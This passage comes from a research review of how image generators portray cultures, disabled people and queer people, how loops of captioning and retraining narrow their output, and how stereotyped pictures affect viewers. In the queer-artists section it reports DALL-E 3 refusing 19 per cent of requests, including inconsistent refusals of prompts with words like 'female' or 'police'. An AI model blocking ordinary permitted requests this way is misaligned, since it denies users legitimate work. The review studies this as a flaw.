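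The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and something demeaning in about half of those. Five groups complained about clothes that came from the right culture but were too patterned or elaborate for ordinary life. Kazakh evaluators found Georgian, Mongolian and Russian elements mixed into pictures of Kazakhstan. Pictures of Irish birthday parties included shamrocks and leprechaun hats. The Mexican group traced the colourful decorations in its pictures to the Pixar film *Coco*, which is about the Day of the Dead.

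The wording of the prompts probably raised the count of stereotypes, since four of the 13 asked for something "typical" or "traditional". But the wording can't explain all of the stereotypes, because the plain prompt for a birthday party produced the worst results.

The groups differed in whether they found stereotypes of their own country demeaning. The Swiss group found every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because the pictures matched the idealised image presented to tourists. The Ugandan group judged 60 per cent of its pictures demeaning. Even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, the pictures showed rural places and poor people, and one evaluator feared they would put visitors off. The Irish group laughed at pictures of relatives gazing at pints of Guinness, though members living abroad minded these more than those at home.

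People within each group also disagreed a lot. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The group averages ran from −0.06 for Nigeria to 0.53 for Pakistan. The Swiss average was 0.29, almost entirely because the group was unanimous about stereotypes and insults; on the other five questions it was 0.01. The Ugandans hardly agreed on which pictures were demeaning (0.09), so their 60 per cent figure averages three people's differing judgements.

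Some disagreements within the groups may reflect members' sex, age or place of residence. Two Nigerian men saw nothing demeaning in a picture of a person in Nigeria, but the only woman in the group, who was also the only one still living there, found it demeaning. In the Korean group, only the youngest member objected to faces with double eyelids, which she connected with the pressure on Koreans to look a certain way. With three people in a group, however, it is impossible to separate these effects from those of temperament.

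The study provides little evidence of how varied Gemini's pictures could be. Pictures made from similar prompts within a short time were often suspiciously alike, even for different users. The researchers suspect that the app was reusing parts of recent results to save computation. If so, the app caused some of the sameness, and an audit of the image model alone would miss it.

### India as the default for South Asia

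Two years earlier, people had complained of being drawn as their neighbours. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) describe *AI's Regimes of Representation* as the first empirical study of image generators in South Asia. They recruited 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh, and grouped them by country, with seven to nine people in each group. At a first meeting, the groups discussed good and bad portrayals in any medium. The researchers then prepared 120 prompts from subjects and wording the participants suggested. At a second meeting, each person studied four pictures for each of four or five prompts. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and from Imagen and Parti, two models made by Google, where the researchers worked.

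Qadri and colleagues sorted participants' complaints into three kinds. One was that models sometimes failed to recognise the subject. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, the models left out the woman and drew a man who looked like a north Indian king. They produced recognisable imitations of Monet and Picasso, but not of the Pakistani painter Sadequain. Participants accepted that a South Asian family has no single correct appearance, but they expected accuracy for subjects with a well-known form, such as a famous building or cricket equipment.

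Participants also complained about what the generators showed by default. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, which fits the usual charge of Western bias, but Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants also objected to India standing in for the whole region. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day", a celebration of Bengali, contained Hindi text. Within India, the default was upper-caste and northern. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) noticed that "Indian cultural dancers" performed upper-caste dances, and that a Dalit family was shown celebrating the festival of Diwali in an upper-caste way. The experiments that compare countries could not have detected this bias within India, because they sort pictures by nationality.

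The remaining complaints were about tropes. A prompt for people spending their day in Peshawar gave one participant a dusty street and a few rickshaws, with none of the city's markets, frescoes or old woodwork. In a "political protest in Pakistan", all the men wore traditional dress and most wore prayer caps, although Western clothes are common there. Participants objected to seeing veils in every picture of Muslim women, but not to veils in a picture of a religious festival.

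Participants' backgrounds affected which faults they raised. The Indian groups said much less than the others about India's dominance, and participants from other castes did not describe the Dalit stereotypes. All 36 participants had to speak English and 17 were academic researchers, so Qadri and colleagues think the views may largely be those of upper-class city dwellers.

The models are also several generations old, so a current one may no longer draw a king for "Heer Ranjha". But in 2025 the Pakistani group in *Back to the Communities* still found that Gemini drew the national dress as a theatrical costume and left out contemporary buildings.

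### What disabled people want shown

In *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 disabled people in eight focus groups describe the stock figures that generators drew for different disabilities. Thieme and colleagues summarise these figures as sad, lonely or incapable people whose equipment was often more prominent than they were. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations...*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) involved disabled people in writing the prompts. Tian and colleagues report that these participants found stereotypes and tokenism, and noticed that the people in the images were white by default.

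Focus groups can identify faults for researchers to count, though they can't establish how often those faults occur. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) follows up the earlier focus groups with software that records what appears in pictures for prompts such as "a person with cerebral palsy". People with a chronic illness often lay in hospital beds with their faces covered. Others wore shorts, apparently to make a disability visible, and some held branches that may have been meant as crutches. Lichtenberg and colleagues' count of wheelchairs shows that the complaint in Mack's title still held for many models in 2026.

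Thieme and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, had the three organisations define what a good picture would show, rather than list faults. Over three months, each representative consulted members, gathered about 400 photographs and noted why each was a good portrayal. All three organisations wanted to show people at work, and their examples included a blind DJ, a politician of short stature and tea pickers. The Kenyan organisations also emphasised education, while the American one emphasised family, friendship and celebration.

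The members did not always agree, and insiders can also leave out part of their own community. At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 blind and partially sighted city dwellers worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they also worried about silencing rural members. Their representative, who had assumed that blind people didn't farm, then travelled to the countryside, met many blind farmers and added farming to the collection.

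The American representative wanted at least some pictures to still show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because this still happens. The whole project faces this tension between countering prejudice and showing life as it is. A collection made to counter prejudice shows how a group wants to be seen, and it may contain a larger share of politicians and a smaller share of unemployed people than a census would. A generator trained to match it could satisfy the community and still be statistically inaccurate.

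The organisations gave these choices more backing than a few volunteers could, but the consultations had gaps. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature spoke to more than 50 members, none of them elderly. The American one has over 7,500 members but consulted only its board and committee chairs. The researchers removed clearly offensive pictures before anyone rated them, to spare the raters, so the ratings don't reflect how common such pictures are.

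### Queer artists and the polished picture

Audits mostly count people and objects, but artists also notice moods and styles that a generator won't produce. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL-E 3 and the language model GPT-4 for five weeks and held two online workshops each week. The artists sent 2,092 requests to DALL-E 3.

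Participants complained most persistently that everything came out cheerful and polished. One asked for a tornado and got an image that also contained butterflies. Another tried many times, with GPT-4's help, to get something ugly or haunting, but never did. A Native American artist wanted pots in the asymmetrical style of the Mexican potter Juan Quezada, but DALL-E 3 filled the empty space with repeated patterns even when his prompt ruled them out. Several artists preferred older models because they found their mistakes more interesting. Taylor and colleagues left DALL-E 3 on its default "vivid" setting, which may explain some of the polish, and the butterflies could have come from prompt rewriting.

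The artists also looked at how DALL-E 3 drew people like themselves. Six pictures of "a queer person" showed thin, rich-looking people of about 22, all but one with rainbow clothes or badges. A lesbian participant made 18 more pictures and saw hardly any feminine people. A third artist asked for "intimacy" 24 times. DALL-E 3 refused five of the requests, and no picture showed a same-sex couple.

The last result proves little because the sample is so small. If one in 20 pictures of intimacy normally showed a same-sex couple, more than a third of 19-picture sets would still contain none. The artist's point about having to adjust the prompt to appear at all is reasonable, but establishing how rare such couples are would take several hundred pictures.

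The refusals are better documented, because the researchers logged every request. DALL-E 3 refused 401 of them, or 19 per cent. "Female" and "body" were among the words most associated with refusal, and "male" was among those most associated with acceptance. The system rejected "police" but accepted "police officer". It could also accept a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next. These associations come from one group's requests. The artists were deliberately testing the limits, so ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals.

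Participants did not always welcome more diversity. One, who wanted to criticise the police, disliked how many of the officers in her pictures were women of colour, and thought this made policing look more legitimate. A rule like OpenAI's instruction to vary gender and descent can therefore offend some of the people it was meant to include.

Other artists found DALL-E 3 useful as it was. A textile artist who doesn't draw well used it to show ideas to clients. A crochet artist used it to make glossy reference pictures of knights, clowns and fungi, though the filter caused more trouble with pictures of women than of men. The model's clean, conventional style was an advantage for this work. Most of the group, however, seemed mainly interested in testing or breaking the models, so they were likely to find more faults than people who just wanted a usable picture.

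### Breakfast, refusal and control

In the workshops for *Back to the Communities*, the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs. Most participants thought this was a problem. Some accepted that a generator needs a default when the prompt is vague, but objected to the default always being Western. They suggested that the system show several pictures from different cultural settings and let the user choose. Another suggestion was to find out who the user is and where they live. Showing a range seems better, because where someone lives is a poor guide to what they eat for breakfast if, for example, they are a Somali living in Oslo. Seeing several settings also shows the user that there was a choice.

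Some participants wanted a generator to refuse when it can't depict something accurately. They would rather have no picture of *canjeero*, a Somali flatbread, than one of Indian chapati or Ethiopian injera. They also thought that a small community should be able to keep its culture out of these systems altogether. Refusing would avoid misleading pictures, but it would not have met the need of a Rohingya participant from Myanmar, who had tried almost every AI platform for pictures of his own culture and was distressed that none could make them.

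Participants disagreed about whether some pictures were harmful. Gemini generated a picture of children using technology in a Congolese village, which a South African participant thought was true to daily life in rural Africa. A British participant objected to the regimented way the children were arranged, and similar pictures reminded her of aid organisations' publicity. Both could be right, since the first was judging whether such scenes exist and the second was judging what they suggest when repeated.

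Researchers have tried to turn communities' knowledge into tools for developers. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) draws its criteria from workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants judged whether a picture of an object from their own culture was fit to represent it to the general public, and explained why. The models trained on the three disability organisations' ratings can work as filters. A general-purpose model let through nearly all the pictures the representatives had rated poor, while the trained models let through 20 to 50 per cent of them and kept 69 to 90 per cent of the good ones. But a filter trained on one person's preferences could create a new narrow default.

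Many participants wanted control more than they wanted better pictures. The American representative in the study by Thieme and colleagues said that disabled people were "very used to things being decided for us", and called the chance to choose the images and the wording life-changing. Her organisation preferred the term "people with dwarfism", while the Kenyan organisation preferred "people of short stature". *Beyond Bias* (2026) describes workshops, including one in Pune, India, where participants worked with their own material. One participant generated pictures and videos based on her embroidery. Participants increasingly saw the tools as a way to think about authorship and culture as well as to make images.

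Others would rather stay out of image generators altogether. In the South Asian groups, one Indian participant hoped that generators would draw attention to neglected folk art, while another feared that they would make traditional designs easier to mass-produce and push the artisans further into obscurity. A Pakistani participant wondered whether it was "better to just opt out", because existing media could never become representative. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) focuses on queer artists in the United States who refuse generative AI. Its findings are not meant to represent queer artists in general, and its sample included no Black artists.

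A right to opt out also requires deciding who can exercise it. The Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments had to decide this for group photographs, where the person donating a picture was rarely the only one in it. Its members agreed to leave out pictures showing strangers and to ask relatives and other people they knew for consent.

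## Feedback loops and records of what users make

The worry from Jyväskylä is partly that pictures will grow more alike as more of them come from machines. An audit shows only how varied a system's pictures are on the day of the test. To study change over time, some researchers feed a system's output back into it, and others track what people post online over months or years.

### A hundred rounds of drawing and describing

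Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, LLaVA, a vision-language model, described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. A language model wrote 100 starting prompts, and a search program kept replacing the most ordinary ones until the set covered a wide range of subjects. The researchers ran each prompt at seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's wording, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

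One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents as war approached. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, which then became a luxurious room, decorated in red by the end of the run. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or cities at night. The researchers grouped the 700 final descriptions by meaning and found 12 recurring motifs, whose style they call "visual elevator music".

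The figure of 12 groups is uncertain. The grouping method assigns every description to a group, and a rule of thumb sets the number of groups. That rule gave between 14 and 20 groups for each randomness setting on its own but only 12 for all the settings together, although the full set can't contain fewer kinds of picture than its parts. Some groups are also broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. Hintze and colleagues give no matching count for the starting prompts, so the size of the narrowing is unknown. The phrase "nearly identical visuals" in their abstract overstates the similarity, but unrelated prompts did repeatedly lead to the same stock subjects.

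The result held up in several checks, though some were more thorough than others. More randomness made the descriptions change more from round to round, but the same motifs appeared. The researchers also paired four image generators with four describing models and ran each pair 40 times, and the pictures again fell into similar groups. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the image generator for only 0.2 per cent. The describing model therefore seems to matter more than the image generator, at least among these models, many of which were closely related.

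According to the publisher's press release, which Milton reprints in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, longer starting prompts made no difference. The paper has no figures for that. The researchers tried longer descriptions but could not compare the drift, because their measure of distance behaves differently on long and short texts. They also let some runs continue for 1,000 rounds but did not analyse these systematically. According to the press release, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later.

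### Why unusual details disappear

In *‘Visual elevator music’*, a commentary on the experiment, Elgammal (2026) points out that every caption loses details, whether a person or a machine writes it. The generator fills the gaps with its defaults, and the next caption describes those defaults as if somebody had asked for them.

A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose the first picture shows a bride in a red dress. Let *P*ₜ be the chance that the dress is still red after *t* rounds, *m* the chance that a caption mentions the colour, and *d* the chance that the generator draws a red dress when the prompt leaves the colour open. If the generator always follows the caption, then

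*P*ₜ₊₁ = *m* · *P*ₜ + (1 − *m*) · *d*

With *m* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.02, the dress is still red 36 per cent of the time after 10 rounds, 14 per cent after 20 and less than 3 per cent after 50. The chance falls towards *d*, the default, and better captions only slow the fall unless they never miss the colour or mention red more reliably than white. On this account the loop removes what the user asked for until only the defaults remain, rather than creating a new kind of narrowness. Running the loop is therefore a good way to find out what the defaults are.

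Real pictures are more complicated because their details depend on one another. Once a caption omits the prime minister, the remaining papers and furniture could easily suggest a library. The instructions may also have steered the results. LLaVA was told to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which might favour storms and palaces over bus stops. Hintze and colleagues report no test with plainer wording. They note that stories passed from person to person also drift towards what the tellers expect, but their experiment had no human group doing the same task, so it can't show that machines are worse than people.

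A single round of captioning and redrawing can change how people are shown when the caption leaves out a feature such as gender. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, started from real photographs. A version of LLaVA described only what the person was doing or feeling, mostly calling them "person" or "they", and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from that description. In a collection of face photographs, women made up 59 per cent of the happy people before the round and 92 per cent after it. The share of happy people who looked Asian fell from 16.4 to 0.65 per cent, and the people shown also became younger.

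Not every change followed a stereotype. In a second collection, women rose from 9 to 20 per cent of the people doing sports. The "before" figures use labels supplied with the photographs and the "after" figures use labels assigned by LLaVA, so part of the change may come from the labelling. Dogan and colleagues also told the describing model to ignore everything except the activity or emotion, so an ordinary caption would probably preserve more detail.

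### Retraining on generated pictures

In the captioning loop, the models stay the same and only the prompt changes, so a user can undo the drift by typing a new one. Retraining is a different loop, in which developers add generated pictures to the collection used to train the next model. Anything lost there is lost for all of that model's users. Elgammal stresses that the experiment by Hintze and colleagues tested only the captioning loop, though the two are easily confused.

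Retraining on generated pictures can lose rare cases by chance. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's pictures shows a particular kind of wedding, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of those pictures. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them shows that kind of wedding, in which case the new model has no example to learn from. With a billion pictures, chance would remove only the rarest scenes.

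Systematic favouring is a bigger threat because guidance, filters and preference tuning can push every generation in the same direction. If each generation multiplies the odds of the more common of two scenes by 1.5, a 60–40 split becomes 92–8 after five generations.

Mixing in real photographs pulls the shares back. Take a scene that makes up 10 per cent of real photographs, and suppose that every model draws it half as often as it appears in the training set. If a share *r* of each training set is real and the rest comes from the previous model, the scene's share *x* of the output settles where

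*x* = ½ · [*r* · 10% + (1 − *r*) · *x*], or *x* = 10% · *r* / (1 + *r*)

If the training set contains no real photographs, the scene eventually disappears from the output. With 10 per cent real photographs, it settles at 0.9 per cent of the output, and with half, it settles at 3.3 per cent. Even with only real photographs, it makes up just 5 per cent, because the model still produces the scene less often than it appears in the photographs.

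Experiments have been less encouraging than this arithmetic, which ignores all the other errors a model can pass on. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (Porres and Gomez-Villa, 2024) summarises work by Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that models deteriorated when they learned only from generated pictures. Adding the same fixed set of real pictures each time did not prevent this, but adding fresh ones did. A fixed set also can't contain a fashion or festival that appeared after it was collected.

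Porres and Gomez-Villa fear that new pictures made by people will run out. They tracked uploads to three art sites up to 2023, including a sample of 250 popular artists, and found that artists who had joined before 2022 were uploading less while newer ones were uploading more. But their definitions make this pattern likely even if image generators had no effect, because some established artists stop posting in any period, and a group defined as having started after January 2022 can only grow from zero. Porres and Gomez-Villa acknowledge that the figures need a proper statistical analysis.

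It is unknown whether retraining on generated images has already narrowed the pictures that commercial products make. Newer model versions have a mixed record, from which researchers can't isolate the effect of generated training data.

### Artists who adopted image generators

Records of what artists post reflect the artists' choices, which a closed loop leaves out. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) compared artists on an online platform who adopted image generators with artists who did not. They measured novelty separately for content (the subject matter and how its parts relate) and for pixel-level visual style.

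After the artists adopted image generators, the average novelty of their content fell, but the novelty of their most original content rose. This can happen simply because people make more pictures. If an artist goes from ten pictures a month to forty, the most original one may be more original than before, even if the typical picture is more ordinary. But Zhou and Lee found that both average and peak visual novelty declined, which is some of the most direct evidence that the pictures people chose to publish became more alike in style.

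A follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), examined 31,076 creators between August 2021 and December 2023. The researchers described the subject of each artwork in text and mapped the texts by meaning. They drew the tightest boundary (a convex hull) around each group's works and counted the works at its corners as new ideas. After the first version of Midjourney came out in February 2022, artists who used AI contributed on average 2.2 per cent more of these works than comparable artists who didn't. When the researchers equalised the number of artworks, the AI users contributed 2.1 per cent fewer, so the gain came from making more pictures.

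A wide boundary doesn't rule out homogenisation, because the boundary depends only on the most extreme pictures. Ninety-nine pictures of elves and one of an office could have a wider boundary than a hundred pictures spread evenly over fantasy subjects. The method also deliberately leaves out style, so its results can't contradict the earlier finding that visual novelty fell.

Artists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from the rest in ambition or taste. Zhou and colleagues therefore matched adopters with non-adopters who had published about as much and were about as prominent, and checked that the two groups' boundaries were similar before Midjourney. A second method, which built a weighted comparison group with the same earlier history, gave similar results. Some artists hide their use of AI, but the findings held when the researchers assumed that up to 30 per cent of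 the comparison group did so. These checks cannot rule out that artists adopted AI just when they were planning to change their work anyway, so Zhou and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. The platform also mainly serves hobbyists.

### Seven months of prompts on Civitai

Users can also narrow the pictures by asking for the same things. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied more than six million prompts from Civitai, a site where people share pictures and modified versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts date from October 2023 to April 2024, when monthly users rose from 8,320 to 21,129.

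The prompts became much more repetitive. The effective number of words, which works like breadth but counts words instead of scenes, fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to under 2,000 in April. By then more than 83 per cent of the distinct prompts were near-duplicates, sharing at least 16 of 20 words with another, up from roughly 70 per cent in the first months. The word "hair" appeared in 93 per cent of April's prompts.

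The pictures showed a different trend. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic used Vendi scores to measure visual variety in samples of 10,000 pictures per month from each of three groups of users. Variety generally rose until February 2024 and then fell markedly. It therefore didn't decline steadily as AI art grew, but a study that began in February would have missed the earlier rise.

Much of the repetition in the text came from one custom model, Pony Diffusion XL, released in January 2024. Its users add a string of quality tags beginning with "score_9" to their prompts. These tags first appeared in February, in 39.6 per cent of that month's prompts. They make the wording more uniform without necessarily changing the subject, and they inflate the near-duplicate count because they take up several of the 20 words compared.

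The link between similar prompts and similar pictures is modest. Across groups of related prompts, picture similarity correlated at 0.33 with shared words and 0.43 with shared meaning. Squaring these correlations shows that shared words account for about 11 per cent of the variation and shared meaning for about 18 per cent, though the paper swaps the two figures. Most of the variation must come from something else, such as the choice of model.

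De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic did not adjust for self-selection. They grouped users by how often they repeated prompts, but those who never repeated one had submitted only about four prompts each, so the groups partly separate casual users from heavy ones. Because many users were new, it is also unclear whether people changed their habits or different people arrived. Many of the prompts asked for erotic pictures of women, so Civitai is a poor guide to what teachers or advertisers request.

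### Whether shared custom models widen the range

A custom model is a model retrained for a particular style or subject, often through a small add-on file called a LoRA. In principle, custom models can remedy narrow defaults, because a community can train a model on what its makers left out.

Zhou and colleagues found some support for this. The AI users' boundary did not expand faster than the other artists' after Midjourney appeared, but it began to do so after October 2022, when Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave users a model they could modify freely. New ideas also came from more people. The top tenth of contributors among AI users made nearly 35 per cent of the boundary works before image generators and about 23 per cent by late 2023, while the top tenth of non-users stayed above 30 per cent. However, the main evidence for customisation's role is the timing. Better models and new editing tools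 arrived in the same period, and the researchers did not compare artists who used custom models with artists who didn't.

The master's thesis on Stable Diffusion versions also found that the pictures users shared from newer models varied more in style. The supply of custom models is large. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) cites an earlier count of 87,000 models on Civitai, and examines a system in which users offer rewards for the content they want. But the rapid spread of Pony Diffusion's tags suggests that a large supply doesn't guarantee varied use.

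The formula for breadth takes popularity into account. If people use ten custom models equally, and each model has one distinct style, the pictures have a breadth of 10. If one model makes 70 per cent of the pictures and the other nine share the rest equally, the breadth falls to 2, although every style is still available. Something similar may have happened on Civitai in 2024, when visual variety fell soon after Pony Diffusion became popular. The timing doesn't prove it, because the number of users was also growing fast, and Pony Diffusion made cartoon and animal-character styles easier to produce for people who wanted them.

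### Loops with people in them

People rarely leave two models to process each other's output for a hundred rounds. They choose among pictures, edit them and start again when they are bored, so closed loops surely exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. Elgammal replies that the experiment is a diagnostic tool, and that people increasingly choose from options a machine has made. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support Elgammal's further claim that cultural stagnation is "already happening", which would need evidence from culture.

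In the example of the bride's dress, suppose a user who wants red checks the picture after each round and corrects a wrong colour only one time in ten. In the long run the dress is red 54 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without corrections. If the user corrects a wrong colour half the time, the dress is red 91 per cent of the time. Even occasional correction therefore prevents most of the loss, provided that the user notices the change and wants something other than the default.

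But people don't always steer away from the default. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) examines 130,882 pictures from 368 daily "remix parties" on Artbreeder, a site where users combine one another's pictures using image models. Each party starts from a single picture, and people build on any entry they like. To measure novelty, the researchers trained a program on half of the parties to estimate how common different kinds of picture were, then applied it to the other half.

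Novelty rose for the first six to nine hours of a party and then fell. Later remixes also tended to differ less from their sources than earlier ones did. Between the early and late parts of a party, the share of close-up portraits of women rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the share of landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1. But the overall range of motifs narrowed only slightly. When the pictures were sorted into 15 groups, their concentration (the inverse of breadth) rose by 0.005. That would reduce the breadth from 15 to about 14 if the groups started out equal in size, and by less if they didn't.

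Users gave slightly more likes to novel pictures but did not remix them more, and they were less likely to build on visually complex ones. The pictures people enjoy looking at may therefore differ from those they find easy to reuse. Youngblood and colleagues can't tell how much of the drift came from these choices and how much from the image models. The rules also encouraged similarity by asking people to keep some aspect of the original. Their statistical model accounted for differences between users, parties and tools, but not for why somebody joined a party or which pictures they saw.

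Whether people depart from an AI's suggestions may depend on what they gain by doing so. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), an experiment on writing, participants moved further from the AI's first suggestions as they worked and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity. The result may differ for pictures, since changing a sentence is easier than redrawing a face.

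Better tools can reduce that effort. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes an interface in which users name the features that should vary, check the mix in a set of pictures and adjust it. In a user study, people made more varied sets with it than with ordinary prompting. The interface is most useful to people who need many pictures, such as textbook editors, because someone who needs only one has little reason to ask for a varied set.

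## Experiments on what the images do to viewers

Even if a generator draws every successful person as a man in a suit, the pictures may not change what viewers think. To test whether narrow pictures affect people, researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show each group different pictures, and compare what the groups say or do afterwards.

### How alike the faces are

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) first audited Stable Diffusion XL. They generated 10,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a person" and used their software to label the apparent race and sex of each face. About 47 per cent looked white, 33 per cent Black, 5 per cent Indian and 3 per cent Asian, and 65 per cent looked male. In a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION's web images, 63 per cent looked white and the sexes were evenly split.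 The generated images had a smaller share of white-looking faces than the LAION sample and a larger share of male-looking ones.

The researchers also measured how much the faces within each racial group resemble each other. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six groups, used a face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers, and calculated each face's average cosine similarity to the others in its group. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces were the least alike. In a small sample that the researchers inspected by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin.

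A network trained on fewer Middle Eastern faces might also be worse at telling them apart, and AlDahoul and colleagues report no comparison with real photographs of the same groups. But when they retrained the image generator on varied photographs from Flickr, similarity fell to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino faces. They used the same measure both times, so much of the original similarity must have come from the generator.

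A second retrained system, SDXL-Inc, changes which people appear. It has 12 versions of the model, one for each combination of six racial groups and two sexes, and picks one at random for each picture according to a mix that the user can set. When the target was equal shares, women rose from none of the firefighters and 5 per cent of the doctors to half of each. The racial shares were less even: 28 per cent of the accountants looked Middle Eastern and 6 per cent Latino, though the labelling software was least accurate at identifying these two groups. Having GPT-4 add a random race and sex to the prompt, much as OpenAI's prompt revision did, also made the shares more even.

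### Six pictures and a question

AlDahoul and colleagues then ran four survey experiments with Americans recruited online, after registering their plans. Participants described the person in each of six generated pictures, including features such as age and race, and then answered one question about the real world. Some saw a uniform set from the ordinary model, and others saw a mixed set from one of the retrained models. For each question, a separate group of 135 people answered without seeing any pictures. The table shows how the viewers' answers differed from that group's.

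| Percentage to estimate | Uniform set | Mixed set | Answers after uniform set | Answers after mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | six white people | one person from each of six groups | no significant difference | lower |
| Men among US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | six men | three men, three women | higher | lower |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | six bearded men | varied facial hair | higher | lower |
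| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | six with head covers | three with, three without | higher | lower |

The paper charts the answers and marks which differences were significant but gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

People's existing beliefs may explain the missing effect for the first question. Suppose someone believes that 70 per cent of chefs are white, as firmly as if they had met 20 chefs, 14 of them white. Seeing six pictures of white chefs would raise their estimate to 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. A mixed set of six with one white chef would lower it to 15 out of 26, or 58 per cent. The mixed set has more effect because it differs more from the existing belief. On this account, stereotyped pictures can appear harmless in an experiment because the stereotype is already widespread.

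Half of the participants who saw pictures learned that AI had made them, while the others were told that an artist had. The label made no significant difference. Neither label presented the people in the pictures as real, so we can't infer from this result whether generated pictures influence viewers as much as news photographs do. The experiment could also have missed a small difference. With about 135 people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

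Ordinary published pictures seem to have similar effects. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, ran three preregistered experiments on magazine covers and film posters, with 600 Americans in each. In one, participants saw eight fashion covers with white models, eight with racially varied models, or no covers. They then rated how strongly they associated words such as "beautiful" and "classy" with each racial group. Across the experiments, the varied pictures reduced bias, and there was some evidence that the uniform ones reinforced it. The same paper found white models on more than 80 per cent of the covers in 13 of 21 national editions of *Vogue*, including the Japanese one, so the all-white set resembled what many readers see.

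### Who looks like a financial manager

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) also found an effect, using a different measure. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Men of all backgrounds hold only 44.3 per cent of these jobs in the United States.

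The experiment had 100 participants, including a control group. In each of 100 rounds, they saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated images of managers, three at a time for a second and a half, while the control group looked at abstract fractal patterns. Both groups then repeated the 100 choices.

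White men's share of choices rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent after participants saw the generated pictures, and fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent after they saw the fractals. The difference between these changes is about 7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 13), or a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task. The fractals control for any effect of repeating the choices, but they contain no information about what a manager looks like. A varied set of generated managers would have been a more informative comparison, because it would have shown whether the mix of people in the pictures caused the shift.

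In another of their experiments, the label did matter. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgement they saw the answer of an AI system that leaned towards "sad". Over six blocks of trials, the share of "sad" among their own first answers rose from 50.7 to 61.4 per cent. When participants believed that the same AI's answers came from another person, the share reached only 55.3 per cent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for the artist label. The AI was answering the same question as the participants, and people may care more about where advice comes from than about who made an illustration.

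### Stereotyped pictures with no measurable effect

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found no harm from stereotyped pictures. Their three studies had 1,881 participants, most of whom believed they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu and judged how many of the four resulting pictures looked like real photographs. Twelve prompts named occupations, six stereotypically female (such as nurse) and six stereotypically male (such as physicist). The researchers controlled how many women and men appeared in the pictures for each occupation.

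Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they sort words into categories. People who associate brilliance with men tend to be faster when words for men and words like "genius" share a key. The comparison group, which had seen only objects such as books and DVDs, showed a fairly strong association between men and brilliance. Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen this association. Pictures that reversed the stereotypes, such as four female physicists and four male nurses, weakened it in both studies. Pictures with equal numbers of women and men had no significant effect.

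The first two results fit the idea that pictures change people more when they contradict what people already believe. The last result fits less well, because equal numbers of male and female physicists also contradict the stereotype, and balanced sets did change the answers in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments measured different things. A person can revise an estimate of how many accountants are men in a few seconds, while an automatic association may take longer to change.

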